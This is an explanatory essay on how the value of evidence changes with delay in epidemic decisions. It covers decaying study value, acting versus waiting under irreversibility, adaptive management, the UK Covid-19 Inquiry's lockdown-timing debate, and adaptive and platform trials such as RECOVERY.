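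Health economists have not always counted the time spent waiting for a study's result. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) criticises calculations that multiply the value per patient by the number of patients eligible over the whole period, excluding only those in the trial. Patients treated outside the trial before the result is available cannot benefit from it either. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, also subtracts the time agencies need for analysis, appraisal, price negotiations and new guidelines.

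Most of these calculations treat the finding as equally useful every month until a chosen horizon, and useless afterwards. Vervaart reports that analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years. If the finding stayed equally useful every month, a result arriving in month 6 would be worth 2.66 × 18 = 48 to the ministry, almost 13 times the figure that allows for ageing. A shorter horizon doesn't solve the problem. A horizon of about five months gives the right total for a result that arrives at once, but zero for one that arrives in month 6, when the correct figure is 3.8.

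Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, argue that the time horizons used in these calculations stand in for changes in technologies, prices and evidence, and that analysts should model those changes directly. In their example, the value of information for the whole decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of resolving the uncertainties that current research could address tended to decline. They warn that modelling these changes is technically hard.

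The age of the data can change the ministry's totals considerably. If the average observation is four months old when the result arrives in month 6, as in the four-month trial described earlier, the result is worth about 6.1, compared with 3.8 if researchers had collected all the data at the start.

The second is whether the ministry can reverse its decision. Suppose the study's result is −8 and arrives in month 6. The estimate for that month is −2, so the ministry switches to the older treatment. By month 12 the estimate has climbed back to zero, and the ministry should return to the newer one. The totals assume it can switch back freely. If it must keep one treatment until month 24, the newer one still leads to about 6 fewer deaths over the whole period, so the ministry uses it despite the result. Under that restriction, a result in month 6 is worth 2.5, which is less than the study costs.

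### Quantities that drift or jump

These results depend on the difference returning to its average. If it follows a random walk instead (the pure drift described earlier), the last reading remains the best guide to the current difference, however old it is, as Davies (2024) shows in *Learning about a changing state*.

For comparison, suppose that the difference between the treatments takes random steps with a standard deviation of 4.8 a month, about as much as it moved in the short run in the previous case. The uncertainty about the current difference then grows from 4.5 just after the study to 12.6 after six months and 20.9 after 18 months. But the study is still worth 2.66 a month at every age, because the difference is as likely to have risen as fallen and the ministry has no better estimate. The convention of constant value up to a horizon is therefore correct for a random walk.

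That value lasts only until newer evidence arrives. If the ministry gets a second study of the same quality in month 12, Bayes' rule gives the new reading 92% of the weight, and the first study's value falls from 2.66 a month to less than 0.01. In Davies (2026), *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition*, the quantity lies between the two cases. Greater persistence has opposing effects in that paper, because evidence goes out of date more slowly but past shocks take longer to die away.

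The same formula can apply when the difference changes suddenly. Suppose the difference stays fixed until a new variant takes over, then jumps to a fresh value drawn from the long-run pattern, with an even chance of a jump every six months. If the ministry can't tell whether a jump has happened, its best estimate after a months is still 2 + 2^(−a/6) × 0.8 × (x − 2), so the study is worth the same.

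The study's value rises sharply if the ministry can see the jump. Its result remains fully informative until the jump, and afterwards the ministry goes back to its prior. The monthly value is 2.66 multiplied by the chance that no jump has occurred. This gives 1.33 at six months, 0.66 at 12 and 0.33 at 18. A result arriving in month 6 is worth 10.1 in total, compared with 3.8 if the ministry cannot see jumps. This is a strong argument for cheap surveillance, such as the CDC's variant tracking, which guided the FDA on antibody drugs.

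### When a later decision date makes a correct answer less likely

In the ministry's case, waiting loses the benefit a good choice would have brought in the meantime. Postponing a decision can also make it less likely to be right, even if observations are free and the delay itself loses no benefit. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) describes how this happens when the world has only two states. Between observations, the probability assigned to each state drifts back exponentially towards its long-run share.

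In Shaiderman and Solan's two-position example, a target in position 1 stays there the next day with probability 2/3, and a target in position 2 is equally likely to stay or move. Over the long run the target spends 60% of its days in position 1, but the searcher starts with a more informative estimate, a 2/3 probability that it is there today. On a set date, she must name the target's position. On each earlier day she guesses and learns whether she was right, which tells her where the target was because there are only two positions.

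If she must answer today, she names position 1 and is right with probability 2/3, or 0.667. If she must answer tomorrow, she first learns where the target is today. If it is in position 1, she names position 1 again and is right with probability 2/3. If it is in position 2, either answer is right with probability 1/2. Her overall chance of being right is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.611. With one more day it is 0.602, and it keeps falling towards 0.6 as the date moves later, even though she gets another observation each day.

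The free observations are worth exactly zero in this example. If she had made none and always named position 1, her chances would have been the same 0.667, 0.611 and 0.602, because seeing the target in position 2 never gives her a better answer than position 1. The whole decline comes from moving the date.

Observations can improve a later decision even when waiting for them is a mistake. Suppose a target is in one of two positions and has a 90% chance of staying put each day, and a searcher is 99% sure where it is today. If she looks every day and learns the target's exact position a day late, her chance of being right is 99% today and 90% on each later day. Without looking, it would be 89.2% tomorrow and 81.4% the day after. The benefit of looking grows from 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points, but she still does best to answer today.

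Free information does no harm in either example, which fits Good's theorem. As the date moves later, the question gets harder faster than the observations make it easier.

It also matters whether the decision maker can choose when to act. The 0.667 is the chance of correctly naming today's position, and the 0.602 is the chance of correctly naming the position in two days' time. A navy that can strike today should do so. If it can only strike in two days, naming the position now would be right with probability 0.602 at best, and it loses nothing by watching until then. The same is true of a ministry that is choosing a vaccine for next winter and cannot vaccinate sooner.

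### What spoils the calculation

The half-life usually affects the answer more than any other input, and it is often the least certain. A result that arrives in month 6 is worth 0.3 to the ministry if the half-life is three months, 3.8 if it is six and 14.1 if it is twelve. The study costs 3, so the ministry should run it in the last two cases but not in the first. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, notes that systematic evidence on how treatment effects change over time is scarce. It lists several reasons they might change, including seasons and novelty wearing off.

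The mistake does further damage after the results arrive. Suppose the ministry believes the half-life is twelve months when it is six. It expects to gain 14.1 from the result, but it gains only about 1.5 because it relies on the reading for too long. From about month 14 onwards, it does worse each month than if it had ignored the study. Calculating the value for a short, a medium and a long half-life takes a few minutes and shows whether the decision to run the study depends on which is right.

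**Ignored options.** The formula compares two options, and leaving out a third can make the value too low or too high. Lee and colleagues applied their three-option version to a trial of single-, double- and triple-inhaler therapy in 449 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Valuing a year of life in full health at $50,000, they estimated that perfect information was worth $1,019 per patient. Double-inhaler therapy looked worst on average, but it had some chance of being the best of the three. Dropping it and applying the two-option formula to the other two lowers the estimate to about $820.

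The calculated value of a study is too high if the calculation leaves out an option that will replace the ones under study. If a treatment better than both of the ministry's becomes available in month 10, a result that arrives in month 6 is useful for only four months. The study's value then falls from 3.8 to 2.6, which is less than the study costs.

A decision-maker may also be able to use later information. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe a planner, Anna, who must position resources for a hurricane that will arrive on Friday. She makes initial plans from Sunday's forecast, knowing that she will get a better one on Monday and that changing plans costs money. The value of Sunday's forecast to her depends on how good the later ones will be and how expensive it is to adjust. If she could move everything for free on Thursday night, she would hardly need Sunday's forecast.

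Suppose the ministry is overconfident and gives its prior a standard deviation of 3 when 10 would be right. It then values a new result at 0.07 a month instead of 2.66. Even over 24 months this comes to less than the study's cost, so the ministry doesn't run a study that could have averted 11 more deaths. It is also unlikely to discover its mistake, since the study would have been the main way to do so. If someone else runs the study, the ministry gives the reading a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.8, and changes its choice only if the reading is below −5.6, when anything below −0.5 should be enough.

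A prior that is too wide makes studies look more valuable than they are. With a standard deviation of 20, a new result seems to be worth 6.8 a month, and almost any study looks worth running. The best check on the prior is how far the ministry's past estimates of such differences have missed. If they have typically missed by about 10, a standard deviation of 3 is too narrow and 20 is too wide.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its width, particularly for old evidence. At 18 months, all of the study's value comes from readings below −18, which are rare under a bell curve. If real differences between treatments are occasionally much larger than a bell curve allows, the formula can misvalue a late result. Lee and colleagues warn that their method can mislead when the normal assumption fails. In that case, analysts can simulate many differences and readings from a more realistic distribution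 and average the gains directly.

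## Choosing to act now, wait, or act while measuring

The ministry choosing between two treatments could switch whenever a new result arrived, but many choices in an epidemic are final. A government cannot recover the trade lost by closing shops against a threat that fades, or bring back the people who die while it waits to act on a real one. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to wait or to hurry, depending on which loss is larger and how soon better information will come.

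### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists first worked out the case for waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Building is permanent, but a planner who preserves the area can still build next year. They showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to build than average costs and benefits suggest, because building gives up the chance to use what people learn later. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

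Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable. The $173 difference is the option value.

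This firm gives up only one year's sales by waiting. In an epidemic, infections can double while a government decides, and a large outbreak cannot be turned back into a small one. A government that waits can still choose not to restrict people, but it loses the chance to control the outbreak early.

### A one-week wait

Suppose a government doesn't know whether a new virus is dangerous. Restrictions cost 100 and prevent losses of 600 if the virus is dangerous, but prevent nothing if it isn't. If the government waits a week, it will learn whether the virus is dangerous, but by then restrictions can prevent losses of only 300.

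Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Restricting now is worth 600p − 100. Waiting is worth p × (300 − 100) = 200p, because the government will then impose restrictions only if the threat is real. The two are equal at p = 0.25, and above that the government should restrict now.

If it had to make a final decision today, it should restrict at any probability above one in six. The option to wait and learn raises that threshold to one in four. At p = 0.2, for example, restricting now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 40.

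If the outbreak grows faster, so that restrictions a week later prevent only 150, waiting is worth 50p and the threshold falls to about 0.18. If they prevent less than 100, waiting is worth nothing and the threshold returns to one in six. Poor information also lowers the threshold. If waiting a week provides only a test that is right 80% of the time, the threshold in the original example falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

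A government that follows this rule will often restrict people for a threat that turns out not to be real. When the probability of a real threat is just above the threshold, this will happen almost three times in four. That outcome alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong, though critics will call the restrictions an overreaction.

The harm that restrictions do matters just as much. If it is 300, waiting is worth nothing, because restrictions imposed after a week would prevent only as much harm as they cause. Restricting now is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. So people who agree about the virus can still disagree about whether to act, because they disagree about how much harm restrictions do.

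### Partial action

The government may also have a third option, which is to ban large gatherings and ask people with symptoms to stay at home. Suppose these measures cost 20 for the week and slow the outbreak enough that full restrictions a week later can prevent 500 instead of 300. Partial action is then worth p × (500 − 100) − 20 = 400p − 20.

| Probability that the threat is real | Restrict now | Wait a week | Partial action, then decide |
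|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −70 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.40 | 140 | 80 | 140 |
| 0.60 | 260 | 120 | 220 |

Partial action is the best choice when p is between 0.10 and 0.40, where it is hardest to choose between the other two options. This holds only if it slows the outbreak appreciably. If partial action raised the preventable losses only from 300 to 320, it would never beat waiting.

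Partial action can also produce the information. Suppose the government needs to know how much people will cut their contacts when asked, which it can learn only by asking them. If it waits a week, it learns nothing, and at p = 0.25 waiting is worth zero because restrictions that prevent only 300 are no longer worthwhile. Partial action is still worth 80.

### When waiting wins: a simulated farm epidemic

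Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, used a simulated livestock disease to test the case for waiting. The disease starts on one of 1,000 farms. Each infected farm initially infects 1.5 others on average and stays infectious for about ten days. The authorities can vaccinate only once, but they choose the day and the number of farms. Vaccinating a farm costs 80% as much as losing one to the disease.

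Across 100,000 simulated outbreaks, the average cost was lowest when the authorities waited 40 days. Waiting helped because many outbreaks died out without vaccination. With these numbers, the chance of this is two in three under the standard formula for the early stage of an outbreak. Waiting also let the authorities learn how fast the disease spread, which helped them judge how many farms to vaccinate.

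Thompson and colleagues separated two effects of waiting, better estimates and time for the outbreak to die out, and found that either alone justified about a month's delay. The best delay was 28 days in outbreaks that would have lasted more than 50 days without control, where waiting only improved the estimates. It was 30 days when the authorities knew the rate of spread exactly, so waiting only gave the outbreak time to die out.

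These are averages, and the authorities have to decide about one particular outbreak. Thompson and colleagues therefore designed the Control Smart Algorithm, which repeats the same steps every week:

1. Estimate the rate of spread from the cases so far, as a range of possible values with probabilities.
2. Simulate the rest of the outbreak many times with vaccination today, and find the average cost.
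3. Do the same for vaccination on each later date, choosing the number of farms by using the extra data that the authorities would have by then.
4. Vaccinate now if today has the lowest average cost. Otherwise wait a week and repeat.

The third step accounts for the value of learning, because the simulated authorities make better decisions later. In one example outbreak, the algorithm recommended waiting until day 29.

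Thompson and colleagues compared the algorithm with simple trigger rules, which commit in advance to acting when a named observation occurs. They tuned each rule to its best setting, which was to vaccinate after 15 days, after a total of eight farms had caught the disease, or when seven farms had it at once. The algorithm had a lower average cost than any of the rules and led to fewer major epidemics. This advantage is partly built in, because the algorithm is designed to minimise average cost and the same kind of model generated both the outbreaks and the forecasts. In a smaller test with 100 farms, the algorithm also did better than the rules when its starting assumptions about the disease were biased. When costly outbreaks occurred, however, more of them were near the top of the cost range than under the simple rules.

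Several features of the model favour waiting. The disease spreads slowly, with infected farms increasing by about 5% a day at first, so a week's delay makes the outbreak only about 1.4 times larger. Vaccination is expensive, and the authorities get only one attempt, so starting early means choosing how many farms to vaccinate when they know least. They also see every infection as it happens, which real authorities never do. Thompson and colleagues say that early control is better if uncertainty resolves slowly, and that withholding treatment from people raises ethical problems. They add that if control is irreversible, it may be best to start with a little and add more as the estimates improve.

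### Adaptive management

Conservation scientists have long used a method called adaptive management, in which they treat each intervention as a source of information about the next one. Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, applied it to epidemics. Managers first agree on an objective, list the possible actions, and build rival models of how the disease might behave. They choose an action and decide in advance what to monitor. They compare events with each model's forecast, give more weight to the models that predicted better, and change the action if the new weights favour another one.

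Shea and colleagues' main example is foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle and sheep. The British outbreak of 2001 cost about £8 billion in total, and the authorities culled around 7 million animals. Scientists disagreed about how aggressively to cull. Shea and colleagues compared four culling strategies under three models of how far the infection spreads between farms.

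In one model, which used the pattern estimated from the 2001 outbreak, the cheapest strategy was to cull infected farms, farms with known contacts and every neighbouring farm, for a loss of £1,162 million in livestock. Sparing the neighbouring farms raised the loss to £1,901 million. In the other two models, sparing them was cheaper. For example, it reduced the loss from £82 million to £55 million if infection mostly stayed local.

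If the authorities consider all three models equally likely and have to choose one strategy for the whole outbreak, they should cull the neighbours, with an expected loss of £541 million. Knowing the right model in advance would save £61 million, or 11%. If they can change strategy after one month, by which time monitoring has revealed the right model, they should instead begin with the milder cull. This saves £20 million, about a third as much as knowing the right model in advance.

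The result depends heavily on the prior. If the authorities give half the weight to the 2001 pattern, they should cull the neighbours from the start. Perfect information at that point would still be worth £46 million, but the one-month review would capture less than £1 million of that. Shea and colleagues assume that changing strategy is free and that a month of monitoring resolves the uncertainty, so real savings would probably be smaller.

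The speed of learning can affect which action to take first. In 2010, Malawi's health ministry began vaccinating children up to the age of five against measles, then found that the outbreak was reaching people up to 25. In a model based on that outbreak, assuming 30,000 doses a day, it was best to start with under-fives if the ministry could revise the age limit within 90 days. If revision took much longer, it was better to start with all children under ten.

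### Acting in order to learn

Managers can use new information when it happens to arrive, or they can choose their first action partly for the information it will produce. Atkins, Jewell and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions*, call these approaches passive and active adaptive management and show that they can lead to opposite decisions.

The model simulates a flu-like outbreak in a town of about 5,000 people, with a vaccine that might work well or hardly at all. Each dose costs 0.6 times as much as an infection, and starting a campaign has a fixed cost. The managers decide on the first day whether to vaccinate and can change that decision once, on a set date. If they vaccinate, they test 35 vaccinated people to see whether the vaccine worked.

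A passive manager knows about the review date but plans as if they will learn nothing new by then. The manager currently believes a full campaign would cost slightly more than it saves, so they don't start one. Without vaccinated people to test, they have learned nothing about the vaccine by the review date, and they still don't start.

An active manager starts vaccinating, continues if the vaccine worked in at least 14 of the 35 people, and otherwise stops. This lowers the expected cost of the outbreak by about 3%. When Atkins and colleagues changed the objective to ending the outbreak quickly, and used a disease more like foot-and-mouth, the active approach shortened it by almost 30 days, or 12%.

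The 3% gain is modest, given that the model makes learning very easy. Atkins and colleagues assume that a test shows immediately and without error whether a person is immune. For most real vaccines, immunity takes a week or more to develop, and managers would learn nothing from a review held too early. The two approaches also tend to agree when managers already have good evidence about the vaccine.

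Managers also have to decide what to learn about. In *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019) combined 37 published models of Ebola with a range of assumptions about how well interventions work in practice. They estimated that resolving the uncertainty could cut expected cases by more than half. Knowing how the disease spreads was most valuable with a large budget, but knowing how cost-effective each intervention is was equally valuable with a small one. Managers can learn how the disease spreads by observing the outbreak, but they learn how well safe burials or home isolation work mainly by trying them.

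### The argument in March 2020

On 17 March 2020, as governments across Europe and North America were imposing restrictions, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned of a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" in a widely read article, *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020), because nobody knew how many people had the virus. He thought that US deaths could be as low as 10,000 or could approach the toll of the 1918 flu. He feared that lockdowns lasting months or years would do enormous harm, and wanted data before governments imposed them.

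Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He argued that governments didn't need to know the fatality rate before acting, because severe cases had become overwhelming in country after country where the virus spread freely. He said distancing would give them time to learn the rest. Other researchers were harsher. According to Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, they seized on Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 and accused him of asking for data while people were dying.

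Ioannidis's own range of estimates supported acting quickly. If a disaster on the scale of 1918 was possible, even a fairly low probability of a serious threat was enough to justify restrictions. His stronger point was that restrictions do harm, which raises the probability needed to justify them. Neither he nor Lipsitch could reliably estimate the harm from a long lockdown, and the British government made little effort to do so at the time.

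Governments lacked important data early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but they could have collected them while acting. Wood and colleagues (2024) point out in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that Britain could process more than 6,000 tests a day by 20 March 2020 and already had a sampling frame for its labour force survey. Yet it did not take its first random samples until 25 April, seven weeks after the first death.

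A rough calculation shows how little testing was needed. If 1% of the population had the virus, swabbing 3,000 people at random would have found about 30 infections and put the true share between about 0.7% and 1.4%. Those tests would have taken half a day's laboratory capacity. Refusals and missed infections would have widened the range, but it would still have been far narrower than the one Ioannidis described.

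### Would a lockdown one week earlier have halved the deaths?

The UK government introduced voluntary distancing on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Heather Hallett, who chaired the public inquiry into the response to Covid-19, summed up that response as "too little, too late" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025. She said that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

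The UK's delay in imposing Covid restrictions was only partly due to waiting for evidence. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* (2025) reports the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that scientists had advised holding restrictions back until nearer the peak. They also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times more cases than they had thought.

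Hallett also argued for partial action. If the government had introduced the voluntary measures sooner, when there were fewer cases, it would have had time to see whether they were working. The lockdown might then have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. She found that by 23 March, ministers' own earlier decisions had left them no choice.

The figure of 23,000 comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock and colleagues, 2021), which estimated that a lockdown a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400. The saving could be anywhere between about 10,000 and 33,000. In the same model, a lockdown a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800. That extra week adds nearly four times as many deaths as the 23,000 added by the week before. It multiplies total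 deaths by 2.7, whereas a week's delay in the simulated farm epidemic made the outbreak only 1.4 times larger.

The Inquiry said in its summary that modelling had "established" the reduction. In February 2026, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation called this wording overconfident in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It also reported that Neil Ferguson, whose evidence the Inquiry had used, had confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the effect of taking all these measures a week sooner, not of imposing a lockdown on 16 March in place of the voluntary measures.

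In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by the conclusion, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model. Hallett had described a consensus in the evidence she heard that the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

A more basic objection is that infections may have been falling before the lockdown began. Wood and colleagues used daily hospital deaths and the usual time from infection to death to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. They found that infections in England peaked before 23 March. A survey gave a similar result when it asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had started.

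They also criticise how Knock and colleagues modelled people's behaviour. In that model, contact rates could change direction only at 12 dates, chosen from the dates of government decisions. When Wood and Ernst Wit refitted it with contact rates that could change at any time, infections again fell before the lockdown. But they also changed several other assumptions and the fitting method, so the flexible contact rates may not explain the whole difference.

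If Wood and colleagues are right, the lockdown itself saved fewer lives than many people believe, though they accept that it probably made infections fall faster. This weakens the Inquiry's claim about mandatory measures more than its claim about timing. If voluntary measures started the decline in infections, introducing them a week earlier could still have saved many lives. The saving would be smaller if people had mainly been reacting to rising case numbers, because the government could not have made that reaction happen a week earlier.

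Other modelling doesn't settle the question. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and could have shortened full lockdown from 69 days to 35. But it assumed that the observed slowdown would have come earlier along with the measures, so it cannot show how much of that slowdown the measures caused.

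An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) argued that locking down one week earlier could not have halved deaths, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. That average is for lockdowns as they happened in many countries, often late, and doesn't cover moving a whole package of measures forward during rapid growth. A better reason for caution is that the estimates stop in the summer of 2020. Knock and colleagues noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. The Inquiry did not say that the UK's total of 227,000 deaths would have been lower.

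Ministers could not have used Wood's analysis in March. The median time from infection to death was about 23 days, so a fall in infections before 23 March would not have shown up in deaths until April. Wood had similar results by early May, but waiting for them would have delayed the decision by six weeks, when the available estimates suggested that each week of delay could double the death toll.

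### Omicron and the decision not to lock down

The same government faced a similar choice in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading. On 19 December its modelling advisers warned that measures introduced later might not prevent very high hospital admissions. They also argued that acting early would leave time to see whether the measures were enough. The government decided against another lockdown, and far fewer people needed hospital beds than in the advisers' main projections.

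Wood and colleagues present this as a failed test of the models. Hallett instead noted that if the vaccines had been less effective, or Omicron as severe as earlier variants, the consequences would have been disastrous, and she criticised governments for having no detailed plans for such a variant. Both can be right, because a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

The projections varied widely because the modellers didn't know how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines would hold up against it. A team at the University of Warwick included a scenario in which the variant was only 10% as severe as Delta, and the actual number of patients fell within its range. Wood and colleagues say the advisers gave this scenario too little weight. The advisers gave more prominence to a model whose range was narrower largely because it left out much of the uncertainty about vaccines.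 This made the threat look more certain than it was, and a government that believed it would have seen less reason to wait for data on severity.

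## Designing trials that can answer early

Investigators fix the size of most trials in advance and report results once, after the last patient's follow-up. When a late answer is worth little, they can choose an adaptive design, which lets them change when the trial stops, how patients are allocated or which treatments are tested as data arrive, following rules set in advance. These rules can save weeks or months, but careless use of any of them can produce a wrong answer.

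### Looking at the results before the end

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 25% to 20%. A trial with 1,090 patients on the drug and 1,090 on usual care has an 80% chance of detecting this with the standard test, which a useless drug passes by luck 5% of the time. The investigators want to check the results halfway and stop if the answer is already clear.

If researchers apply the standard test halfway through a trial and again at the end, a useless drug gets two chances to pass, and the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to 8.3%. The risk doesn't quite double, because the second look includes the patients from the first. With five evenly spaced looks the risk is 14.2%, and with enough looks it approaches 100%.

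A stopping boundary corrects this by making each test harder to pass, so that the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look for the p-value, which is the chance that a useless drug would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict early and close to the usual threshold at the end. In effect, it requires the same lead in lives saved at each look.

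| | One test at the end | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value needed halfway | – | 0.0294 | 0.0052 |
| Lead needed halfway | – | about 30 deaths | about 39 deaths |
| p-value needed at the end | 0.05 | 0.0294 | 0.0480 |
| Lead needed at the end | about 38 deaths | about 42 deaths | about 39 deaths |
| Chance that this drug ends the trial halfway | – | 42% | 21% |
| Average benefit reported after an early stop | – | 7.3 points | 8.5 points |

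Pocock's boundary is twice as likely as O'Brien and Fleming's to end this trial early, which matters if people outside the trial are dying because they can't get the drug. But a p-value of 0.04 at the final analysis would no longer count as significant, and the trial would need about 11% more patients to keep its 80% chance of success, compared with less than 1% more under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary.

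Under either boundary, a trial that stops early exaggerates the true benefit of 5 points. The trial stops halfway only if the first patients on the drug have done very well, which selects for trials with lucky early results. A stricter boundary makes early stops rarer and the exaggeration larger.

Readers can correct for much of this by combining the result with a prior. The estimate halfway through this trial has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If drugs of this kind rarely change the risk of death by more than 5 points, a sensible prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and Bayes' rule cuts a reported 8.5 points to about 4.2. Doctors should probably still use the drug, but a ministry deciding how much to pay for it should use the smaller figure.

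Investigators can also stop a trial because success has become unlikely. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) compares several rules for this. One calculates the chance of passing the final test if the drug has some assumed effect. When both groups have had the same number of deaths halfway through the example trial, that chance is 21% if the drug lowers mortality by 5 percentage points and 0.3% if it has no effect. A Bayesian rule averages this chance over the possible effects, weighting each by its current probability.

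### When results lag behind recruitment

Interim analyses help only if results arrive while patients are still joining. If the example trial enrols 100 patients a day and counts deaths within 28 days, it finishes enrolling after 22 days, but results for the first half of the patients are not complete until day 39.

Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, treat stopping as a decision with costs and benefits. They compare a new treatment with the standard one. Each pair of patients costs a fixed amount, and a known number of future patients will get whichever treatment the investigators choose. Before each pair joins, the investigators compare two values:

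1. They could close recruitment, wait for the results of the patients already treated, and then choose a treatment.
2. They could recruit one more pair, see the next result that comes in, and face the same decision again.

Investigators can decide when to close recruitment by comparing the value of closing it now with the value of enrolling more patients. They value further enrollment by working backwards from the largest trial they would allow. The value of closing now includes what they will learn from enrolled patients whose results are pending, so they can close recruitment before the evidence is decisive if those results are likely to settle the question. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) applies the same comparison to experiments in general, where most methods for choosing the next measurement don't address when to stop.

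In one illustration, each result takes a year and the trial enrols 1,000 pairs of patients a year, so it must enrol 1,000 pairs before anyone sees a result. Each pair costs 500, and 20,000 future patients will get the chosen treatment. Chick and colleagues express the new treatment's extra benefit in money per patient, and their prior for it has a standard deviation of 2,000.

If the prior mean is zero, the formula from the ministry's calculation gives those first 1,000 pairs a value of about 15.2 million, and they cost 0.5 million. Committing in advance to a second thousand would add only 0.36 million in value, less than it costs. It is better to decide as the results come in, and continue only if the two treatments still look close.

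If the prior mean is 3,500, the investigators are about 96% sure that the new treatment is better, and the best plan is to enrol about 400 pairs, stop, and wait a year for the results. If the prior mean is 5,000, even a trial of 1,000 pairs would be worth only about 52,000, a tenth of its cost, so the investigators should adopt the treatment without a trial. For the same reason, they should reject without a trial a treatment that looks as bad as this one looks good.

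Chick and colleagues also applied the model to a trial of drug-coated stents, which hold open narrowed arteries. The trial recruited 1,058 patients in seven months and followed each for a year, so no interim look could have shortened recruitment. With a prior that favored neither stent, they estimated that their sequential design would have been worth about $20 million more than a trial of the original size. They assumed that two million later patients would benefit, so the gain was about $10 per patient. Results from the patients still in follow-up would have reversed the choice no more than 3% of the time.

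Slower recruitment makes a sequential design look better relative to a fixed one, because fewer patients have outcomes still pending at any moment. But in the stent example, faster recruitment gave the higher total value. Investigators who can recruit quickly should do so, even if this leaves no time for an interim analysis.

In the model, the treatment's true effect never changes and the number of future patients doesn't shrink while the trial runs. In an epidemic, the effect can change and the number can shrink, and either is a reason to stop the trial sooner.

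### Testing several treatments in one trial

A platform trial is a standing trial in which treatments enter and leave under one protocol, usually with a shared control group. Four treatments with 2,000 patients each can share 4,000 controls, for a total of 12,000 patients, whereas four separate trials with equal groups would need about 21,300 to be as precise. But if the shared controls do badly by chance, all four treatments look better than they are.

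Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments in this way. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford, finished a draft protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, according to REF 2021, the national assessment of research at British universities. The investigators could change the list of treatments as they went: they replaced interferon beta with azithromycin in an early version of the protocol and added plasma from recovered patients on 23 May. The James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* explains that the investigators made the control group twice as large as each treatment group because so many comparisons relied on it.

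The trial required little work from hospital staff. They enrolled patients on a website and filled in one follow-up form for each, and the investigators took the rest of the data from routine health records. UKRI, the government agency that helped fund the trial, says in *Two years on* that more than 1,000 people joined within 15 days of the trial's public announcement on 23 March.

Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the final results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. When the trial began, many guidelines advised against steroids for Covid-19, but in some groups of patients up to half received them. The investigators randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 482 patients (22.9%) died in the dexamethasone group and 1,110 (25.7%) in the usual care group. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 17% lower with dexamethasone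 (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%).

The benefit of dexamethasone depended on how ill the patients were. Among those on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among those receiving oxygen only, 23.3% died with it and 26.2% without it. Among those who needed neither, more patients died with dexamethasone (17.8% against 14.0%), though this difference could have been due to chance.

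The investigators announced the preliminary results on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined and 98 days after the draft protocol. British hospitals adopted the treatment the same day. Patients who had joined after 19 May had not yet completed 28 days in the trial, but this made little difference to the results. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) put the reduction in deaths at 35% for patients on ventilators and 20% for those on oxygen. The final figures were 36% and 18%.

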